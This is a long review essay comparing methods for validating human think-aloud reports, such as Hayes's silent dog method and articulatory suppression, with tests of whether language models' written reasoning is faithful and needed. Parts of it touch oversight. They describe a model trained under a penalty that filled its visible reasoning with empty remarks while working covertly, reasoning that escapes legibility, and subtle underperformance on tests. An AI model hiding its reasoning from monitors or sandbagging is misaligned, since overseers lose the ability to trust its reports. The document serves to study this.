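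Replay tests the content of the words by giving one person's recorded talk to somebody else. If newcomers read "press eight times, then the arrow" and start pressing eight times, those words can produce the behaviour. Cabello and O'Hora think this is probably the method's most important strength. When talk merely matches performance, either could have caused the other, or something else could have caused both. In a replay, the experimenter controls who gets the words, so a difference between newcomers who get them and those who don't must come from the words.

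Replay alone shows only how words affect the person who receives them. An experienced cook can dictate an omelette recipe that a beginner follows successfully, even though the cook never recites it at the stove. Hayes's method therefore also needs masking, which tests whether the original speaker was relying on words. Masking also makes the comparison with silence more informative. If interfering with people's self-talk has no effect on their performance, then finding that thinking aloud has no effect either is unsurprising and provides little evidence.

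### What the results can show

Each control can come out either way, which gives eight possible patterns. The last row of the table covers four of them.

| Does thinking aloud change performance? | Does masking change performance? | Does replay change newcomers' performance in line with the content? | What the experimenter can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Self-stated rules partly govern the behaviour, and the spoken rules do the same job as the silent ones |
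| No | Yes | No | Something that the distractor disrupts matters, but nothing shows that the recorded words express it |
| No | No | Yes | The words can instruct other people, but nothing shows that the speaker relied on them |
| No | No | No | Nothing, because the talk may be irrelevant or the experiment may be too insensitive |
| Yes | Either | Either | Nothing about silent self-talk, because thinking aloud changed how people did the task |

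Cabello Luque and O'Hora hold that only the first pattern allows valid inferences from what people say. That rule is reasonable for learning what silent people were telling themselves, but stricter than necessary for other purposes. If masking hurts performance and replay helps newcomers, that is some evidence that language matters for the task, even if thinking aloud also made people better or worse at it.

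Even the first pattern doesn't show that people's spoken thoughts describe what they use when silent. Suppose a task requires people to wait three seconds before each press, and one person times the wait by silently running through a line of a song. When an experimenter asks for her thoughts, she says "wait three seconds, then press" and times the wait by counting instead. She does equally well both ways. Reciting the alphabet would disrupt the song, and newcomers who read her words would learn to wait three seconds. Her results would fit the first row, although she never mentioned the song.

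A reader who wanted to know how this woman timed her presses would get the wrong answer. A behaviour analyst could reply that the song and the spoken rule do the same job, and that the method was never supposed to show more than that. Hayes and colleagues do qualify their claim, saying that the method can reveal what someone was thinking "in a functional sense".

### Eight presses or three seconds

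Cabello, Luciano and colleagues (2004), in *Human Schedule Performance, Protocol Analysis, and the "Silent Dog" Methodology*, applied part of the method to 12 undergraduates. The students earned points by moving a black circle across a six-by-six grid on a computer screen to a symbol. To make each move, they had to meet a hidden requirement with the space bar and then press an arrow key. On the fixed ratio 8 schedule, the requirement was eight presses. On the other schedule, which rewards a low rate of responding, it was a single press after at least three seconds without pressing. Pressing the arrow too soon reset the count or the clock.

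The students were warned in the instructions that the requirement might change, but they could tell which schedule was running only from whether the circle moved. Each student did two sessions of about an hour on the same day, and each session went through the schedules twice, always starting with fixed ratio. A student who failed to make three correct moves in a row within 15 minutes didn't go on to the low-rate schedule.

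Six students thought aloud and six worked silently. The researchers gave three students in each group extra verbal tasks to disrupt their self-talk. The tasks appeared on screen for 30 seconds at a time, twice during each schedule. They included counting forwards and backwards, multiplying two numbers, spelling a word backwards and repeating "red rose" many times.

To measure how well each student had adapted, the researchers divided the student's rate of pressing on the fixed-ratio schedule by the sum of the rates on the two schedules. Someone who pressed 120 times a minute on fixed ratio and 20 times a minute on the low-rate schedule would score 120/140, or about 0.86. Someone who pressed equally fast on both would score 0.5. These were the scores of the 12 students:

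| | With extra verbal tasks | Without extra verbal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | 0.485, 0.692, 0.869 | 0.808, 0.533, 0.831 |
| Silent | 0.482, 0.675, 0.580 | 0.821, 0.802, 0.473 |

In every cell, two students adapted to both schedules and one adapted only to fixed ratio. Cabello and colleagues saw no obvious difference between thinking aloud and silence, which is what the method requires.

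Their evidence on masking is harder to interpret. Overall scores hardly differed between students who had the extra tasks and those who didn't, which isn't surprising because the tasks took up only a minute of each schedule. The researchers report that the tasks did affect performance while students were doing them, and they show a record of one student who was moving the circle steadily but made no correct moves during the tasks. By the end of the experiment the effect had disappeared. That student was also thinking aloud, so the record shows what happened when someone had to interrupt their spoken reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about whether silent students depended on inner speech.

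The researchers then sorted what the six talking students had said into counting, planning, describing, complaining and everything else. Students who counted more tended to score higher (a correlation of .76), and those who described more tended to score lower (−.87). Cabello and colleagues call both correlations significant, but with only six people, a correlation of .76 passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. Counting made up 41% of the remarks of two students, one of whom scored 0.808 and the other 0.533.

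The order of events is better evidence than the correlations. One student hardly counted in the first session and adapted to neither schedule. In the second session, the student began to count and then mastered the fixed-ratio schedule. When the low-rate schedule began, the student stopped counting and performed poorly until the counting resumed. Cabello and colleagues argue that if success had produced the counting, success should have come first. This is a fair argument against counting as mere commentary, but a student who suddenly suspected that the number of presses mattered might start both counting and pressing more carefully, and the counting would come before success in that case too.

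A replay could have helped settle this, but the researchers didn't run one. They instead cited earlier studies in which people did better on interval schedules when encouraged to count. Those studies show that counting can help, but not that anything these six students said would have helped a newcomer. The talk of the student who mostly described the task might well have been useless.

### Shopping and safety at work

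Cabello Luque and O'Hora found only six studies that explicitly used the silent dog method in the thirty years after Hayes proposed it. Four of them applied all three controls.

One of the four is by Taylor and O'Reilly (1997), who taught shopping skills to people with developmental delay. The learners followed a set of instructions in a role-play while talking aloud, then did it again silently, and performed about equally well. They did worse when they had to repeat random numbers. The instructions also worked when the researchers used them to teach new people. These results fit the pattern Hayes was looking for. But the rules came from the researchers' own training, so the study is better evidence that people can silently follow instructions they have learned than that the method can discover rules people make up for themselves. Each learner also talked first and stayed silent second, so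 practice could have made up for any loss from staying silent.

Alvero and Austin (2006) studied why people who check whether others are working safely become safer themselves. One possibility is that they start giving themselves reminders. Cabello Luque and O'Hora summarise the study's two experiments. In the first, adults did a simulated job with and without thinking aloud, and also while doing a distracting task. Thinking aloud did not affect how safely they worked, but the distracting task did. In the second, new participants received the safety-related remarks from the first and behaved more safely. This supports the idea that such remarks can make people safer. But almost any safety reminder might help someone who hadn't been thinking about safety, so the second experiment is weaker evidence about whether the original workers needed to remind themselves.

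The other two studies with all three controls had similar results. In his 2005 doctoral thesis, Cabello had people learn which pictures and smells belonged together, and found that what was said by people who had linked several items at once also worked well as instructions for newcomers. Arntzen and colleagues (2009) recorded one boy with autism as he worked through a series of computer tasks, and used what he said to teach the tasks to a second boy.

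All six studies got the result their authors needed from every control they applied. Perhaps the method works well, and the researchers chose tasks in which people really do talk themselves through the steps. Failures may also have gone unpublished, or the studies may have been too small to detect a failure.

### Finding no difference

Hayes's method depends on finding no difference between thinking aloud and silence, and small studies easily produce that result. In the experiment by Cabello and colleagues, the students who thought aloud averaged 0.70 and the silent students 0.64. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the 12 scores, runs from −0.16 to 0.29. The results are therefore compatible with thinking aloud lowering scores somewhat or raising them by nearly 0.3, about the gap between a student who adapted only to fixed ratio and one who adapted to both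 schedules.

The extra verbal tasks lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. This 0.08 drop was the effect the researchers hoped to find, but on the same measure the effect they hoped not to find was 0.06. They based their case for masking on what happened during the tasks rather than on the overall scores, but they had no moment-by-moment test of whether thinking aloud made a difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then testing enough people to rule out a difference of that size. Testing each person both aloud and silently also helps because it removes the differences between individuals, as long as half of them start silently. Researchers can't conclude that there is no difference just because they didn't see one. The large review by Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud usually has little effect on accuracy, but the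 silent dog method depends on this being true for the particular task and people being tested.

### What a distractor disrupts

Masking is meant to interfere only with self-talk, but spelling words backwards while pressing a key also requires people to read the word, remember its letters and divide their attention. Any of these demands could make them press wrongly, even if they had never talked to themselves about pressing.

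Cabello and O'Hora recognise the danger. They say that a distractor must be compatible with the task, so someone pressing a button can recite letters but can't write on paper. They admit that, of the activities they tried in a study then under way, some hardly disrupted people and others were incompatible with the task. They list the same activities as in the 2004 experiment. In later work they used only counting forward and reciting letters, which were about equally difficult and disruptive.

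Even these are not neutral. In the 2004 experiment, students sometimes had to count forwards and backwards while also trying to make eight presses. They could easily confuse the two sets of numbers. That would suggest they were keeping track of a number, but not that they were doing so in words, since a mental picture of the digits might be just as easy to confuse. One remedy is to add an equally demanding distractor that involves no language, such as tapping a rhythm, and see whether the verbal one disrupts performance more. Psychologists who study verbal interference often do this, but Cabello and colleagues did not.

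The effect had disappeared by the end of the 2004 experiment. The students may have learned to do two things at once, or they may have needed to count at first and later pressed correctly out of habit. Cabello and colleagues noticed that the students' remarks became shorter and rarer, which fits either explanation. If the students did stop needing the words, the same person could pass the masking test on the same task in the first ten minutes and fail it an hour later. An experimenter who compared talk with silence early on and tried masking only at the end would then be combining evidence about two different ways of doing the task.

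### What newcomers do with the words

Newcomers in a replay usually know that the words are meant to help them. According to Cabello and O'Hora, experimenters should present the recorded talk to people who are about to start the task and tell them to consider it. This makes the talk an instruction, even if it wasn't one for the person who first said it. A student who muttered "eight again" after each success may have been describing what his fingers had just done, but a newcomer can learn from the same words how the task works.

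Hayes's method tries to guard against this by requiring the change to be consistent and related to the content of the talk. An improvement in newcomers' scores that any encouraging chatter could produce wouldn't count. A more demanding replay would use people with different habits. For example, one student might always press nine times and say "nine", while another presses eight times and says "eight". If newcomers reliably pick up the habit of whichever student they read, the words carry specific information about how that student behaved. But the words would carry the same information if both students had only been describing themselves accurately.

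Refining replay can't close this gap, because the newcomer is a different person from the speaker. Only masking can show that the speaker needed words, and it can't show which ones. The conclusion that these particular words governed this person's behaviour is therefore an inference to the best explanation, not the unambiguous answer that Hayes and colleagues promise. The inference may be very good if a person counts aloud, loses track when they can't count, and can teach others the task by telling them to count.

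### When thinking aloud gets in the way

A more recent series of experiments suggests that requiring people to talk can itself interfere. The experiments are about equivalence classes, which are groups of things that people come to treat as belonging together without being taught every connection. *Verbal Mediation During Auditory Equivalence Class Formation* (Dingus, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) used groups of three everyday sounds. Students learned, for example, that the sound of a rocket engine went with the sound of an electric razor and also with that of a film rewinding. They were then tested on whether they would put the razor and the film together.

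In an earlier study by Sordello and colleagues, students had to talk aloud during such tests, and only four of the eight formed the classes. Dingus and colleagues suspected the talking had interfered. They had eight new students take the tests silently first and then repeat one test while talking aloud. This time six of the eight formed the classes.

Two extra successes are very weak evidence. If thinking aloud had no effect, and ten of the sixteen students were going to succeed regardless, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two studies about 60% of the time. The two studies also tested different groups of students. Dingus and colleagues say only that the talk requirement could have influenced the earlier failures, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

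Talking might interfere partly because of how Dingus and colleagues instructed their students. Ericsson and Simon's standard instructions are to act as if alone, and not to plan or explain what one says. Dingus and colleagues instead gave students an example in which someone solves a sum while describing each step, and two observers sat about half a metre away. Describing steps to an audience is closer to explaining one's thoughts than to voicing them, and Ericsson and Simon would expect it to change how people think. That change could as easily improve performance as harm it. Cabello Luque and O'Hora cite a 2013 study by Plancarte and colleagues in which people who gave verbal reports generally did better on an ordering task than people who worked silently.

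In their 2016 review, Cabello Luque and O'Hora found no standard way of doing any part of the silent dog method. Some researchers gave people practice in thinking aloud and others didn't. Some stayed in the room. Distractors ranged from reciting the alphabet to solving maths problems, and lasted for the whole task in some studies and for short periods in others. Researchers also disagreed about how to turn a transcript into something a newcomer could use. That choice can decide the result, because a newcomer may learn much more from a tidy summary than from the original mumbling. Few researchers had tested whether these choices mattered. Cabello Luque and O'Hora blame this partly on the labour of recording, transcribing and coding hours of speech, which leads most researchers to publish one interesting study and then move on to something easier.

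## Removing the written reasoning

Hayes's first control depends on people being able to keep talking to themselves silently when they stop thinking aloud. A language model that has to answer immediately can do much less reasoning without writing. It can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something, so removing the text also removes computation.

Hayes's method fails if people perform differently when they talk than when they stay silent, but experimenters who remove a model's written reasoning want to measure that kind of difference. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% without the reasoning, the model needed the writing for many of its correct answers. It may have needed the text's content or only the extra forward passes used to write it, and removing both at once can't show which. If the answers stay the same, the model could have reached them without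 the text, though it may still have used the text when it was there.

### Forcing a direct answer

The basic test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question, let it reason in writing, and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, but write the opening of the reply for the model, such as "The final answer is:", so that the answer has to come next.
3. Stop the model after a few tokens, so that it can't start reasoning inside its answer.
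4. Repeat this for many questions and compare the two sets of answers.

Many researchers try to remove written reasoning by asking the model for only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. They tested how much this matters, mainly on 29 models that anyone can download. Each model answered questions in three conditions: with written reasoning, when asked for the final answer without any working, and with the start of the answer already filled in and a limit of 16 tokens.

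When asked for only the answer to problems from two maths sets, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time. A language model judged a sample of these long answers and found a step of reasoning in about two thirds. Even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers about a third of the time.

The most accurate model Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths problems, written reasoning improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave when asked for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The 2.7-point figure understates how much the model benefited from writing, because 79% of its supposedly direct answers were long. If long answers are about as accurate as full reasoning, and short ones about as accurate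 as forced answers, then asking for the answer alone should reveal only 21% of the 16.0-point gain, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

This problem is getting harder to avoid, because the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### Poor answers and poor prompts

A forced answer can also score poorly for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. The model may be unused to having its reply started for it, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Ariel and colleagues found one model whose answers changed unusually when they started its reply. But the wording of the request mattered little once they forced the answer. Average accuracy on grade-school maths stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings.

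Other changes to the prompt have larger effects. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of these questions right when the prompt included the question once, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated it five times. Greenblatt doesn't know why repetition helps. It may make the task clearer, but it also gives the network more positions at which to compute.

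Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples to discourage reasoning, and marked any response wrong if it came back with reasoning. This unusual setup may have lowered the model's score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software returning the text, in which case the score would overstate how well it does without reasoning.

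If a model answers wrongly when forced to answer without written reasoning, it has failed under only one prompt, and a better prompt might have succeeded. A correct forced answer is stronger evidence of what the model can do without writing, provided that it didn't guess or reason out of sight. The accuracy of forced answers is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of that ability.

### The tests of 2023

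Many later experiments build on four tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023). The main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. The researchers gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of written reasoning per question. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

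In the early answering test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, starting with no sentences, and had the model answer from what was left. They then plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after its complete reasoning. The area above that curve is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer, and it grows the more often the answer changes.

In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. One question said that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

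The table gives a score for each test, along with the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
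| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra.

The logic questions show that answers can depend on written reasoning even when it does little for accuracy. Reasoning barely improved the model's score on them, yet cutting it short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra. This can happen if the reasoning corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. The model got fewer than half of these questions right with or without reasoning, and if it was unsure of its answers, whatever argument it happened to write may have been enough to change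 them.

On all eight sets, adding mistakes to the reasoning changed answers more often than truncating it did. But the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so it might sometimes have reached a different answer even if the added sentence had been correct. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

The researchers used the other two tests to check what in the text might be improving the answers. In one, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model then continued it. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. In the other, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths. The dots didn't help on any of the tasks and made the model slightly worse on some, though some later models do benefit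 from filler.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion. When they asked models to add between 2 and 16 numbers, larger models again depended less on the written reasoning, and every model depended on it less when the sum was easier. They described the smaller models' reasoning as more faithful, but they measured how often the answers changed, and reasoning can be accurate without changing the answer.

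The smallest models gained little from reasoning, presumably because they weren't good enough at it. This may explain why Ariel and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the 2023 result. On competition maths, the downloadable models they tested gained about one more point from written reasoning for each additional point of accuracy on forced answers. Those models had at most 35 billion parameters, and the problems were hard for them. A model may benefit most from written reasoning when it can't solve a problem immediately but can solve it in steps.

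### Averaging over the whole text

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned early answering into a score that takes account of probabilities. Suppose the reasoning has *T* tokens. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the first *k* tokens, and *p*ₜ the probability when it has all of them. The causal importance of the reasoning is

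*CIR* = (1/*T*) × the sum, over *k* from 1 to *T*, of *JS*(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ).

*JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution is like a biased coin that lands on the model's final answer with probability *p*. If *H*(*p*) is the coin's entropy, or how unpredictable it is, then

*JS*(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2.

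With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the coins are the same and 1 when one always lands on the answer and the other never does.

In an invented example, the reasoning is four tokens long, and the model then gives its answer with probability 0.9. If the probability was 0.1 after each of the first two tokens and 0.5 after the third, the four divergences are 0.531, 0.531, 0.147 and 0, with an average of 0.30. The table compares this example with two other invented cases.

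| Case | Probability after each token | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| The model works towards the answer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| The model has almost decided before it starts | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.004 |
| Only the last token makes any difference | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 |

A score near zero is fairly easy to interpret, because the model would have given much the same answer wherever the text stopped. A high score is harder to interpret, because the test can't show whether the earlier tokens mattered. In the last case, which scores highest, the first three tokens had no detectable effect, but they may have been either essential preparation or padding.

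Yu and colleagues used the score to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. The importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In one extreme case, a Llama model learning a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

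The researchers suspected that the model didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks. To check, they trained it again in the same way but made it answer straight after the question. They also used a second score, which measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On tasks where both scores were low, the models that had learned to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that had learned to answer directly. Where either score was high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

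Training on 20,000 examples largely answers the worry about poor prompting, because it gives the model ample opportunity to learn to answer directly. But training produces a different network, and that network's success shows only that a model of that size can do the task without written reasoning, not that the model trained to reason could have done so. The truncation scores are better evidence of what the model trained to reason can do without it.

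A model may also ignore its reasoning because the reasoning is poor. On eight tasks where the importance score for reasoning was near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, the score was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the model was considerably more accurate. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the original training hadn't taught the model how to use it. On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

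Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model directly for a high importance score. The score went up and accuracy stayed about the same, so it seems possible to make a model depend more on its text without making it better at the task. Concrete steps and explicit calculations also became more common, which suggests that the model learned something more useful than withholding its answer until the last line. That alone could in principle earn the reward, as in the third invented case.

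Other researchers remove one step and leave the rest. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time on sentiment and maths questions. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. The paper calls reasoning "decorative" when its steps are rarely necessary, but overdetermination could produce the same result. If a film review is obviously negative, each of three steps may be enough to show it, so removing any one of them would not change the answer, although removing all three might.

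### When writing makes answers worse

Verbal thinking sometimes makes people perform worse. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face were then less able to recognise it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models versions of six tasks on which psychologists had found similar effects. Written reasoning clearly hurt the models' performance on three of the six.

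In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, called an artificial grammar, and had to say whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most other models also did worse with reasoning, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. The largest gap was between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons and scored 36.3 points lower. Because this gap is between two different models, it doesn't show how reasoning affected either one.

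In the second task, models had to pick out a face they had just seen from five similar ones. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one model's drop was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task was to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the category correctly for 80% of the vehicles, while the number plate identified every vehicle uniquely. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the whole list when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by following the predictive feature and ignoring the exceptions.

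Results like these are good evidence that written reasoning affects answers. If GPT-4o had settled on its answer before writing a justification, the justification wouldn't have made the answer worse. The vehicle task also suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, since GPT-4o made the mistakes one would expect from someone looking for a rule. When Liu and colleagues told models to match number plates, reasoning no longer hurt their performance.

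On the other three tasks, reasoning affected models differently than it affects people. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning made GPT-4o much better at noticing it, from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Liu and colleagues suggest that models know more formal logic than the people in the original study, who had no training in it. Another task is to judge how high to fill an empty glass so that, when tilted, its water would reach the rim at the same angle as the water in a glass of a different size. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses, but models probably can't do that, and reasoning made no significant difference to their performance. In the last task, people choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they can't keep in mind. Models can look back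 at every fact, so reasoning mostly helped them.

Liu and colleagues went looking for failures, so their results don't show how often reasoning does harm.

A drop in accuracy can also have other causes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 pairs of models on factual questions, with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning improved accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average gain was only 2.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 11 points with reasoning, but the paper attributes losses like this mostly to models refusing to answer more often when they reason. The benefit also disappeared on the hardest questions. Writing can't supply a fact that a model never learned, though it may help the model retrieve one it has stored.

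### What models can do without writing

How much a model needs to write depends on how much it can do in a single pass, and that ability has changed quickly. One way to measure the ability is to ask questions that chain facts together. For example, a model might have to say who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. It has to recall that the atomic number is 37, and then that Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937. If it can't write anything down, it has to do both steps inside the network.

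In 2024, language models seemed seriously limited in their ability to combine facts without written reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including GPT-4o, that were trained on invented facts so that they couldn't have seen the combinations before. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

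Greenblatt used real facts and tried to choose combinations that models were unlikely to have memorised or to guess. These are some of the scores for direct answers:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

A filler count from 1 to 300 before the answer raised the scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-fact questions and 18% of the three-fact questions right. On four-fact questions, every model scored at or near chance.

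In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and he proposed two questions as a test. The easier one was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, which gives 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler. Both versions of Claude Opus that Greenblatt tried got it wrong every time.

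Models were better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number, as one would expect if a single pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a few steps in sequence. Recall also seems to be part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the chains of two or three facts and more than 75% of the chains of four.

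These results don't overturn the ones from 2024, since Greenblatt didn't test invented facts. A model may have learned a well-known fact from thousands of documents, which could make the fact easier to use in the middle of a chain.

On maths problems, the effect of removing written reasoning depends heavily on difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that reasoning models cut off before their first step could already answer about 20% of a set of grade-school problems in some widely used languages. On problems from the AIME, a much harder competition for high-school students, they rarely had the right answer before reasoning at length. Qwen4-Max lost only 16 points on its competition problems when it had to answer immediately, but those problems had been public for years, and the direct-answer test can't show whether the model worked out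 the answers or remembered them.

The most capable models still benefit greatly from writing out their reasoning on long problems. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the length of maths problem that the model could solve with 50% success, where length is the time people need to solve it. The company withheld the figures but says the length was much greater with written reasoning than without. It argues that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it beyond what fits in a single pass. That argument gets weaker as models can do more in a single pass, and Anthropic acknowledges that some worrying behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may not take many steps.

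*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) suggests how written reasoning may change as models improve. Developers of commercial models usually hide the raw reasoning, so the researchers gave the models a custom tool that led them to write their intermediate steps where others could read them. In competition maths, science and programming, the models answered much better with these steps than without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote relatively little. The researchers think that it worked out the elementary steps internally and wrote down only the crucial ones. The text alone can't confirm this, because the model may not have needed the missing steps at all.

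## Replacing the reasoning with an unrelated verbal task

Making a model answer directly removes both the content of its reasoning and the extra computation. One way to separate the two is to replace the reasoning with irrelevant text.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained a model to answer two maths questions in one reply, with a passage of reasoning for each, and penalised it for working on the second question in the first passage. The model learned to fill the first passage with empty remarks, and it got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting the remarks lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing them with a single random token restored it completely. The model needed some text there, whatever its content, so deletion alone would have made the remarks look slightly useful.

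Psychologists use a similar method with people, keeping their inner speech busy during a task. Hayes's masking control is one version, but most such experiments are unrelated to thinking aloud.

### Keeping people's words busy

The most common method is articulatory suppression, in which a person keeps repeating a syllable or word while doing the main task. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) explains that some researchers use it to find out whether language helps with a task, while others use it in studies of visual memory to stop people from putting what they see into words. Verbal shadowing is more demanding because the person repeats continuous speech as they hear it, so they have to take in language as well as produce it.

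Any second task can distract people, so the experiment also needs a comparison task that doesn't use language. Suppose people solve 90% of some puzzles in silence, 60% while shadowing speech and 75% while tapping along to a changing rhythm. Shadowing lowers their score by 30 points and tapping lowers it by 15, so only the 15-point difference can be attributed to language.

This subtraction works only if the rhythm task is as demanding as the speech task. Perry and Lupyan (2013), in *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us*, describe a case where the non-verbal task was apparently easier. Newton and de Villiers had argued that a verbal task, but not a non-verbal one, made people worse at a test of understanding that someone else held a false belief. Dungan and Saxe then used verbal and non-verbal tasks closer in difficulty, and both disrupted people about equally.

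### Left of the blue wall

One of the best-known experiments with verbal shadowing grew out of work on rats. In a rectangular box, a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right has the same layout as the corner diagonally opposite. Disoriented rats look for hidden food about equally often in both corners, even when smells and differences in brightness could distinguish the two. Children aged 18 to 24 months do the same in a white room with one blue wall, while adults go to the correct corner.

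Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suspected that adults manage this by combining shape and colour in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". Children start to succeed at about six, when many also begin to use "left" and "right" to describe places. But the two abilities might develop at the same age without one depending on the other.

In the first experiment, 16 students watched someone hide a ring of keys in one corner of a small felt-walled room. The students closed their eyes, turned around at least ten times, then opened their eyes and pointed to where they thought the keys were. With no second task, they usually pointed to the correct corner. When they had to repeat newspaper articles about politics as a tape played them, they pointed about equally often to the correct corner and to the other corner with the same shape. Much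 like the rats, they still used the shape of the room but no longer used the colour of the wall.

The students always did the shadowing trials first, so practice might explain some of their later success. Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues doubted this, because the order of conditions had made no difference in an earlier study. But nobody in that study did a second task, so its evidence is only indirect.

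For their control, the researchers had people reproduce clapped rhythms that changed every eight beats. To compare the difficulty of shadowing speech and shadowing rhythms, they had 15 other students search a screen for an L among Ts while doing one or the other. The rhythms disrupted the search slightly more, if anything, and students complained more about them. But with only five students in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

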